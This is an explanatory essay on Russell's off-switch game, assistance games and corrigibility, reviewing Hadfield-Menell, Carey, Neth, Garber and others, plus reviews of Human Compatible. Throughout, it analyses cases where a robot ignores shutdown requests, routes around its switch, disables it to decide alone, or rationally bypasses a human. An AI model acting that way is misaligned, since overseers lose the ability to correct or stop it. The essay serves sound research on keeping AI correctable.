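A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is at least zero and switches it off otherwise, so waiting pays max(U, 0). The robot does not know U and has to average over its beliefs. Acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth

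E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the average of U and at least 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or stopping.

To see how much better it is, let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected good the action might do and L = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected harm, each counted as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L and waiting is worth G. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is

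Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

A robot that waits avoids the harm L if it would otherwise have acted, and gains the good G if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational agent's decision worse on average. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative. If the switch were pressed at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, so it could never exceed the better of the two. Uncertainty alone also has no effect, because a robot that can't learn more about the reward behaves as if the reward equaled its average, as in the deployment phase of the 2016 game.

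### Booking a hotel

The usual worked example comes from page 198 of Russell's *Human Compatible*. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) retells it with an assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. The average is +10, so if Rob can only book or do nothing, he books.

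There is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and its average value to her in those cases is +30. In the other 40% of cases its average value is −20, but if Rob asks first, she can decline and get 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. The difference of 8 is the expected harm that asking avoids, 0.4 × 20.

The result holds even when Rob is confident, but the advantage of asking shrinks. In Neth's second example, Rob's belief runs from −10 to +90, so he is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks and gains half a point.

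### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, however much she likes or dislikes the hotel. Rob then gets G only when she answers correctly, and suffers L when she doesn't:

(1 − *e*) · G − *e* · L = 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*

With *e* at 10%, asking is worth 15.4. It falls to 10, the value of booking at once, when *e* = 8/26, or about 0.31. If she is wrong more often than that, Rob does better to book without asking. At *e* = 0.5 her answer is random, and asking is worth 5, halfway between the values of booking and doing nothing. In general, asking is best only while *e* is below min(G, L) / (G + L).

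People make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with the common exponential rule for human error, under which the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a higher β means more mistakes. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and at a very large β she presses the switch at random. In the hotel example with β = 10, Alice accepts a hotel worth −2 to her about 45% of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2% of the time. She is wrong about 14% of the time overall, and asking is worth about 16.5. If she made mistakes at the same rate regardless of the stakes, asking would be worth only 14.4.

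When the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived an exact formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² · E[π̇] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π̇ is the rate at which the human's probability of letting the robot go ahead rises with U, so its average roughly measures how rational she is. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. A robot therefore keeps waiting for a less reliable human only if it is also less certain, and Hadfield-Menell concludes in his slides that uncertainty has to grow with human error to preserve corrigibility.

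Sometimes the robot should not wait. One of their examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations where the robot received a noisy signal of the human's preference, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

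*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, generalises the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this treatment represents an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. It instead models her as someone who reasons well within the limits of her abilities.

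### Does uncertainty guarantee deference?

The fourth edition of the textbook states the result more strongly than the theorem does. It says a machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective", a sentence that the 2020 LessWrong post reproduces.

Suppose Rob's belief about the hotel is uniform from +10 to +60. Booking and asking are both worth 35, because Alice would say yes in every case. If she gives the wrong answer even 1% of the time, asking is worth only 34.65, so Rob books without asking. The second part of the theorem excludes this case by requiring the robot's belief to put some probability on U > 0 and some on U < 0, since being unsure how good an action is gives the robot no reason to ask unless it also thinks the action could be bad.

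The "only if" half is true inside the game. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so either G or L is zero and waiting has no advantage. With a perfectly rational human, the robot is indifferent between waiting and making the correct choice itself. With any other human, it prefers to decide for itself, unless U is exactly zero. Outside the game, the "only if" half is false, because a designer could give a robot a fixed objective that rewards being off. That robot would be certain of its objective and would prefer to be off, like the useless robot in Hadfield-Menell's slides.

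Stated accurately, the theorem is that, if the human is rational and asking her has no drawbacks, the robot gains by waiting if and only if it thinks its action could either help or harm her. Russell has stated the conditions with varying care. In his slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), the conditions are that the robot is uncertain and the human uses the switch only when that leads to better outcomes. In a later set from the Future of Life Institute (2019), the theorem is that the "robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off", and the next line is "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial".

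### Errors in the machine's model

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey built small games in which a programmer has made a mistake.

In these games, the human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it earns 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

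The faulty robot still has the correct probabilities for θ and still learns from the human, but it takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because it believes that action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can't get more than 2 in any other game, so she loses on average whatever she does.

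Carey then gave the robot an off switch, which the human can ask it to use after it has chosen the risky action. The faulty robot ignores the request. It is uncertain about θ, but all the values it considers possible are on one side of zero, as they were for Rob when his belief ran from +10 to +60.

He tried several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. The human then recommends the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else, which earns her 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, the faulty robot takes that route.
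- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. A robot without the error then shuts down too, and the human earns nothing.
- They can pay the robot exactly what it expected to earn by continuing, a method called utility indifference. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. If avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, the method fails.

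The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. A defender of the off-switch argument could reply that a well-designed robot should allow for the possibility of a sign error in its own code. Carey answers that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Real systems will rely on shortcuts, and a shutdown button is there in case one of them is wrong.

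Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had proposed a safeguard in 2017. The robot first follows orders while checking how well its model predicts them, and if the predictions are poor, it keeps following orders permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then always takes the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown instructions forever.

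Carey's games are contrived, and they don't show how common such errors would be. They do show that a robot can be uncertain about the human's objective, as the textbook's condition requires, and still refuse to shut down. Carey would prefer a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify, which would work even if they had made serious mistakes elsewhere. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system in the assistance-game framework, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone. A University of Cambridge seminar notice, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, lists both papers and mentions disagreement over whether inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee corrigibility in all cases.

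### When the machine has learned enough

The robot defers because it has something to learn, so its reason to defer may run out as it learns. Suppose that after years of booking hotels for Alice, Rob believes that this one is worth between +5 and +15 to her. Asking is then worth as much as booking, and any inconvenience or risk of error makes asking the worse choice. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave pointed out in a 2022 LessWrong post that the original result depends on free human feedback. In Russell's version of the example, Rob would still ask if the interruption reduced the value to Alice by up to 8 points. When his belief runs from −10 to +90, he would not ask if the interruption reduced it by more than half a point.

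The simplest reply is that a robot that knows what Alice wants doesn't need an off switch, because it will do what she wants anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this reply in a footnote but don't fully accept it. The robot may know her preferences exactly but lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous.

They also raised a version of the objection themselves. In their game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide. In reality it may have other sources of information, and then it may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and decide for itself. For example, Rob might read Alice's old emails about hotels. If he learns as much from them as he would from her answer, he can do as well without giving her a veto, and if she sometimes answers wrongly he can do better. *The Veto Variable* (2026)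 concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture" as well as to the accuracy of the robot's uncertainty.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that has taken in all the evidence it expects to get from people gains nothing more from their objections, even if it is still uncertain.

Whether it is dangerous for the robot to stop deferring to the human depends largely on whether its initial set of possible preferences included her true ones. If it did, and the robot updates correctly on good evidence, it will usually be right when it stops deferring. If it did not, as in Carey's games, more evidence makes the robot more confident in a wrong answer, and it stops deferring in exactly the situation the switch was meant for. The human can't tell the two robots apart by asking them, since both are confident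 and can cite what they have learned about her.

Milli and her colleagues argued that when a human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on what she really wants can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. This is a good argument against blind obedience, but it assumes the robot has a good model of her.

### Neth's two reasons to refuse

In a paper forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, Neth accepts that it makes sense to describe machines as following decision rules and asks which rules lead them to defer. He gives two reasons why even an uncertain robot might not defer.

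The robot may choose to avoid the information. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Many people don't maximise expected utility, because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that people who choose like this sometimes rationally avoid free evidence, since it might mislead them. The same can happen to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. A referee suggested not building such machines. Neth replied that many of us are sensitive to risk and may want machines that choose as we would, so giving them up would be a significant loss.

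Exact updating is also too hard for any real computer in large problems, so machines will approximate it. An agent that assigns any probability to updating wrongly will face some situations where it should refuse free information. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced machine would realise that its own updating might fail.

The other reason is that Alice's answer may not match what she wants. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Neth applies the earlier calculation with *e* to the example in which Rob is 90% confident. There, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, and Rob books without asking if *e* is more than about 1.2%. The threshold in Russell's example is much higher, at 31%, only because Rob began with much more doubt. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough.

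This example separates learning Alice's answer from deferring to it, which the original paper treats as equivalent. Suppose that she errs 2% of the time and says no. Rob works out that there is still about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, and that the expected value of booking it is about +2.8. He would like to hear her answer, since hearing it does no harm, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. If he has to obey the answer, asking is worth a little under 40, which is less than booking without asking, so he prefers not to ask. A robot that correctly values a person's answer as information may therefore still not defer to it.

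Neth considers several replies. One is that designers might program the robot to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but a robot with such a poor model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Another is that Rob may be right to overrule an unreliable Alice. Neth agrees, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But people turned to the off-switch game because they found it so hard to write down the right reward function. The right prior is presumably just as hard to write down, so if deference depends on it, the game has not removed the difficulty.

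Neth argues that even if refusals were rare, a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and adapts an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. High stakes alone do not cause a refusal, however. If Rob thinks a plan has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −1,000, acting has an expected value of −40.5, so he will either ask or switch himself off. He goes ahead on his own only if he gives the disaster too little probability or too little weight. The danger again comes from a bad prior, combined here with a human whose answers are not perfectly reliable.

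Neth ends with a dilemma for "provably beneficial" AI, Russell's term for machines that can be proved to benefit people under stated assumptions. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions, but these may not apply to real machines, and they can prove very little from weaker assumptions that fit more machines. He thinks there may be a set of assumptions in between, and that his argument is compatible with the broad idea of teaching machines our preferences over time.

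### When the machine knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human has all the robot's information and also knows her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell is one of its six authors, so the qualification comes from within the research programme. The paper still assumes that the human is rational, that asking her does not reduce the payoff, that both players share a payoff and that the game lasts one round.

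In their example, a woman wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
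| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she says no, because the average of +3 and −5 is −1. On version 2.0 she says yes, for an average of +2. The pair's average payoff across the two versions is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. On version 1.0, where the human would have said no, running the legacy code gains three points. On version 2.0 nothing changes, because she would have said yes and lost the same point. When the assistant asks, she knows that the code is modern and can answer correctly. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75, which is higher than under any other plan. So a robot should sometimes act without asking the human, even if it shares her payoff exactly and she is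 perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these two cases, a better-informed human does not always get more deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the pair earns 1. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the pair earns 4/3. Her extra information makes a better division of labour possible, which in this case involves less asking.

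Communication doesn't reliably fix this. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer. But if it has only a limited set of possible messages, adding one message can change the best plan from always asking to almost never asking. Similar results hold when the human doesn't consider why the assistant is asking, an assumption Garber and colleagues find more realistic.

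The assistant bypasses the human only when this raises her expected payoff, but the paper notes that the model's payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, so a plan that maximises it may not be good for her. The paper leaves open whether its examples resemble common situations. The result mostly undermines the use of deference as a test of good design, because a well-aligned assistant with private information may sometimes avoid its off-switch, and an observer who sees this can't easily tell the assistant from a badly aligned one.

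### Safety without relying on uncertainty

Some recent work supplements uncertainty with other safeguards or replaces it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the game in formal decision theory and argues for adding incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities. An agent with incomplete preferences may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another.

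*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar kind of strict priority. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain an off action that gives zero reward forever, a catastrophic action, and a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest normal one. The paper instead gives the agent several separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards.

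The proof does not directly refute the off-switch argument, because it concerns an agent that values the rewards it gets after tampering as much as the original ones. The robot in an assistance game is supposed to value what the human wants, which tampering with a reward signal would not change. But this protection holds only if the designers have correctly specified how the robot's payoff depends on the human's preferences. Carey's faulty robot is an example of what happens if they haven't.

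## Human Compatible, 2019

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, the year before the fourth edition of the textbook. He wrote it for general readers, though Russell says in the preface that he also hopes to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. The first three chapters deal with intelligence and where AI may be heading, the next three with what could go wrong, and the last four with his solution, the assistance game. The argument has four steps:

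1. Machines will eventually make better decisions in the real world than people do.
2. People cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A machine with a wrong objective does more harm the more capable it is.
4. Designers should therefore build machines that pursue people's objectives and are uncertain what those objectives are.

### The case against fixed objectives

In 2019 Russell estimated that machines would take about eighty years to make better decisions than people, and he thought it quite unlikely to happen within a few years. He argued for preparing anyway, using an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain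 reaction that same day. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it does not show that AI is one idea away from success, and Russell himself thought several breakthroughs were missing.

Russell also thinks the money at stake makes progress hard to stop. In his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he compares a trip to Australia in 1800, which cost a billion dollars, took ten years and probably ended in death, with a trip today, which costs a thousand dollars and takes a day. If AI made everything else cheaper in the same way, everyone on Earth could have a respectable standard of living, which he values at $13.5 quadrillion.

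Some critics, including the writer Kevin Kelly, say that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies in the IEEE Spectrum extract that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees either. He adds that chimpanzees still survive only because people allow it.

Russell relies on examples to support the claim that nobody can write down a complete objective. He cites the stories in which the third wish always undoes the first two, but his main modern example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Designers usually tell it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. The software can do this by learning what users like, but also by making them more predictable, and Russell argues that people with extreme political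 views are easier to predict.

Suppose a user clicks on half of the articles that suit her present views, so that 100 of them bring 50 clicks. The software could instead begin with 20 more extreme articles, of which she clicks on 40%. If these change her views so that she clicks on 70% of the next 80, the software gets 8 + 56 = 64 clicks. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the software needs no concept of politics. Russell also blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, a much bigger claim than his argument needs and much harder to establish.

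A machine with the wrong objective causes a catastrophe only if it is capable enough. Russell imagines a geoengineering robot that removes the acid from the oceans by a method that also suffocates everyone. A weak robot with the same instructions would do little damage. Two sceptics, Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, reply that machines will not seek power or protect themselves unless somebody builds in those drives. Russell answers, as he does with the coffee robot, that power and survival help with almost any objective.

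If all of this is right, it is a good argument against giving powerful machines fixed objectives, but it does not show that uncertainty is the only alternative. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a blog review by the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that AI might instead take the form of many small services, none of which can affect very much. Hanson credits the idea to Eric Drexler.

### The three principles

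Russell's proposal changes one word in the definition of a good machine. Under the standard model, machines are intelligent if their actions can be expected to achieve *their* objectives. He wants machines that are beneficial, meaning that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. His three principles for designing them restate the proposal in his 2016 slides:

1. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences.
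2. At first, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate evidence of what they prefer.

The principles are guidance for designers, not rules that the machine consults. In the first principle, "preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. This includes other people's welfare, so someone who wants a life of self-denial also has preferences. The machine has no separate goal of self-preservation.

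Under the second principle, the machine must assign a nonzero probability to every logically possible preference. This is because, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so a machine that has ruled out someone's real preferences can never learn them.

The third principle treats any choice as evidence. Suppose people can have $10 million for certain or a 1% chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble is worth a dollar more on average, but most people would take the certain money. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would tempt them to give up the ten million, they said about 50%. An observer can conclude that

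0.5 × U($1 billion) = U($10 million)

so a billion dollars is worth only about twice as much to them as ten million. In ordinary life the evidence is more ambiguous. An interview with Russell, *The flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, includes the example of a person using a cash machine. If the person steps back and does the whole thing again, an onlooker might suspect a way round the withdrawal limit. If someone is filming, the person is probably an actor and isn't after money at all.

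### What "provably beneficial" promises

On his 2020 slides, Russell sums up the advantage of provably beneficial machines by saying that better AI leads to worse outcomes with a fixed objective but to better outcomes with an assistance game.

The simplest proof of the second slogan takes one line. Suppose that one of the things the robot can do is nothing. The human acting alone beside an idle robot is then one of the pairs of policies open to them, so the best pair cannot be worse:

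V(best pair) ≥ V(human alone, robot idle)

where V is the human's expected reward. A more capable robot has more policies to choose from, which can only raise the left-hand side.

The proof assumes that the robot finds the best pair, or at least a good one, and that the human plays her half of it. Finding the exact best pair is usually too hard. V is also an average over the prior, the robot's initial probabilities for her preferences. If the prior is wrong, the inequality gives no guarantee for real people. Even if the prior is right, a person with unusual tastes may end up worse off than with no robot.

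Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, examined these conditions in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*. He notes that Russell tries to make sure the true preferences are among those the machine considers, partly by letting it add features nobody had thought of. Turner doesn't see how this solves the problem of a machine that learns all it can from people and then stops accepting correction. He also points out that the machine needs a good model of human mistakes. If a man orders pineapple pizza, he may like it or he may have misread the menu, and a machine that mistakes a misreading for a preference will keep bringing him pineapple pizza.

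Russell's slides state the theorem "Robot is provably beneficial" and also list the cases of many humans and non-rational humans as extensions of the basic theory. Since every real application involves both, the theorem is best read as a result about a simple model that shows what a guarantee might look like.

### The reviews

Most newspaper reviewers liked the book. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, and Richard Waters in the *Financial Times* praised its rigour. James McConnachie of *The Times* was less convinced, writing that "Its technical parts are too difficult, and its philosophical ones too easy." Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics AI uses for reasoning under uncertainty, wrote in an endorsement that the book had made him a convert to Russell's concerns. Pearl is the kind of specialist Russell hoped to reach, though publishers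 select endorsements that favour the book.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed *Human Compatible* favourably on his blog Slate Star Codex. In *Book Review* (2020), he wrote that the book is important mainly because it shows that top scientists take AI safety seriously. In the book, Russell quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start working on the problem without any panic.

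Dihal (2020), who studies how people tell stories about AI, found *Human Compatible* one of the clearest introductions to the subject. But in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, she argued that too many authors were writing about superintelligence while existing systems caused injustice, used up electricity and threatened privacy. She agreed that a few people should work on superintelligence, but stressed "a few". Russell's usual answer to people who say it is too early to worry is that nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with an asteroid due in 2069. This doesn't address Dihal's complaint, which is about what gets neglected in the meantime. She reports that Russell accepts that too much attention to superintelligence could leave other threats short of research and money.

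Hanson rejected the asteroid comparison because we know what an asteroid is and when it will hit, whereas a warning about superintelligence is more like a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when nobody could have done anything useful with it. He also thought that Russell was asking for far more than a few bright people. Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that optimise simple fixed objectives, including, on Hanson's reading, route planners that minimise travel time. Hanson overstates the demand. In a passage he quotes, Russell says that the standard model worked well while machines were stupid and could do little, and that it fails as they become more intelligent and their reach becomes global. But Hanson is right that Russell is asking for much more than a modest research programme, because Russell wants to replace part of the foundations of AI.

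The most hostile reviews disputed that superintelligence would be dangerous or even possible. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that Russell had not shown that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. He also argued that a robot that suffocates humanity to clean the oceans would not be intelligent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would keep such a machine in check.

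Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In his view, a machine can understand that its plan causes problems for people and still have no reason to stop, if its objective doesn't include those problems. This is a good reply if knowledge and goals are separate, as they are in the textbook's agents, which have a model of the world and a utility function. Leslie and Mitchell doubt that knowledge and goals would be separate in anything with general intelligence. Neither position has been proved. An assistance game would use the common sense that Mitchell has in mind, since a machine that understands people has better evidence of what they want.

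The book surprised safety researchers less. Rohin Shah covered it in a bonus issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, rearranging the argument for readers who already knew the field.

### Are preferences the right target?

A proof that a machine satisfies people's preferences is of limited use if the preferences are flawed. Russell first considers the complaint that they are inconsistent. Utility theory requires preferences to be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Russell gives the example of a person who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot serves, the person would prefer a different one. The robot can't satisfy these preferences, but it can act on consistent ones, such as a preference for any pizza over none.

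He adds that much apparent inconsistency comes from the difficulty of the decision. People can't find the best move in chess either, and nobody concludes that they don't want to win. He assumes something weaker than rationality, which is that a person who could watch two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, could say which life they preferred, or that they didn't mind. To avoid catastrophe, people would only have to recognise a catastrophic future when they saw one.

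This is a reasonable defence of preferences as a goal, but it gives less support to the third principle. Since nobody can watch the films, the machine has to work from the muddled choices people actually make, and so it depends on the model of human error that Turner asked for.

Russell concedes that people's preferences also change. The usual mathematics assumes what economists call stationarity, which means that if two futures begin with the same event and a person prefers one of them, they still prefer it after the event has happened. This assumption lets a person's utility be a sum of rewards over time, as in the 2016 assistance game, but Russell accepts that rational agents don't have to satisfy it.

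Preference change matters more when the machine causes it. The 2016 game rules out manipulation by assuming that θ never changes. An assistant that talks to someone every day will affect what they want, so its designers will have to decide whether it serves the person's earlier or later preferences. If it serves the later ones, it has the same incentive as the social media software to make people easier to please. If it serves the earlier ones, it may hold someone to tastes they have outgrown. Russell's group at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley, has worked on the problem since. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, lists a paper on estimating and penalising the preference shifts that recommender systems cause.

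The broadest objection came from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values cannot be traded off on a single scale. They deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

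A defender of Russell can reply that preferences in his sense already include moral concerns, and that a machine could be uncertain about the standards of a role just as it can be about preferences. The point about values on different scales is harder to answer. In the test with the two films, people can prefer one life or be indifferent, but they cannot say that they are unable to compare a life as a monk with a life as a parent. Negotiators will also disagree about standards, though Russell's approach runs into disagreement too.

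### One machine, many people

Russell discusses disagreement using the example of a robot called Robbie and its owner, Harriet. If Robbie cares only about Harriet, it may steal for her, and strict liability would only teach it to avoid detection. Even a law-abiding Robbie would jump queues and find legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. But if Robbie cares equally about everyone, it will spend its time on strangers in greater need, and nobody will buy it. Russell tentatively suggests that Robbie should give Harriet some extra weight, perhaps in line with what she paid, and that society might compensate her when Robbie helps others.

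Hanson replies that any extra weight for Harriet could bring back the stealing and queue-jumping. He would accept loyal robots because, if nearly everyone has one, the robots will watch each other, much as people do now. A commenter on his review objected that Robbie could treat harming people differently from failing to help them. This seems closer to how employees behave, since they work for an employer without stealing for them. But Robbie would then need a clear idea of what counts as harm, which he can't get from Harriet's preferences alone.

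Even if everybody agreed on how to combine preferences, the robot would still have to find out what they are, and people might mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, extends the model to N humans. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot maximises some combination of them, such as the total or the reward of the worst-off person. A single human and the robot want the same thing, but when there are several humans, each wants to maximise their own reward rather than the combination, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

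Suppose five friends each show a robot which of three activities they like, and the robot then copies the most popular choice, breaking ties at random. Ann values swimming at 0.5, chess at 0.4 and karaoke at 0.1. Two of her friends choose chess and two choose karaoke. If Ann honestly chooses swimming, the robot picks chess or karaoke at random, which is worth 0.25 to her on average. If she pretends to prefer chess, chess wins and she gets 0.4.

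The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that hardly any system avoids this. Fickinger and colleagues call a system "straightforward" if every person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. They show that when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, the only straightforward deterministic systems are those with just two possible outcomes and those in which one person decides. Letting the robot choose at random does not help much.

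They also tested a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a small grid world with three features, one simulated human valued the first two features almost equally and ignored the third. When the other human cared only about the first feature, her best demonstration was honest, but when she cared only about the third, she did better by misrepresenting what she valued. This shows that a person can gain by manipulating the robot, though an algorithm computed the misleading path, and real people may be less calculating.

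Lying is less attractive when a demonstration has real consequences. Ann loses 0.1 every time she plays chess instead of swimming, and gains 0.15 every time the robot acts on the false impression. If there are *d* demonstrations and the robot then acts *n* times, lying pays only if

0.15 × *n* > 0.1 × *d*

With three demonstrations and two robot actions, she breaks even. Fickinger and colleagues build on this effect. In their setting, the robot decides at each step whether to act itself or let one of the humans act and collect the reward from their choice. They propose a system of this kind that gives people an incentive to reveal their preferences in full and comes close to the best total.

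Serving several people is harder than serving one, even when everyone is honest. A robot that serves one fairly sensible human can copy her most frequent choice. But if two of three people slightly prefer A to B (0.55 to 0.45) and the third cares only about B (1 to 0), A is the most popular choice while B has the higher total value, 1.9 to 1.1. Choices reveal which option each person likes best but don't directly show how much they care. The game also doesn't address the philosophical question of whether 0.55 means the same for one person as for another.

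### What the book adds, and the 2023 edition

*Human Compatible* argues that fixed objectives are dangerous, in steps that a reader can challenge individually, and answers opponents by name. Students can learn to solve an assistance game without considering whether fixed objectives are dangerous. The book also covers subjects missing from the 2016 mathematics, including misuse of AI and, in a full chapter, the ways people complicate the theory. Its four appendices introduce search, logic, probability and learning, but do not replace a course.

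The 2019 text predates ChatGPT. According to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), a new edition appeared on 28 September 2023 with a new cover and an added afterword. Russell writes in the preface that the 26-page afterword covers developments between 2019 and 2023, when large language models reached the public.

By 2023 Russell regarded language models as a serious obstacle to his programme. In his summary in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he calls them opaque, because nobody knows the principles on which they work internally, and says AI is progressing extremely rapidly. He no longer presented human-level AI as a distant prospect, and told the senators that many researchers felt it was on the horizon.

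In the CHAI progress report, Russell and his staff explain that opacity matters because a proof has to cover unexpected situations, so it isn't enough for a system to seem to work. They cite research in which people beat superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that would not fool a human player. The theorems about assistance games apply to a machine that is known to be solving one. A trained language model may behave like a helpful assistant, but its developers cannot yet show what objective it is pursuing, or whether it has one.

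## What the fourth edition of 2020 says

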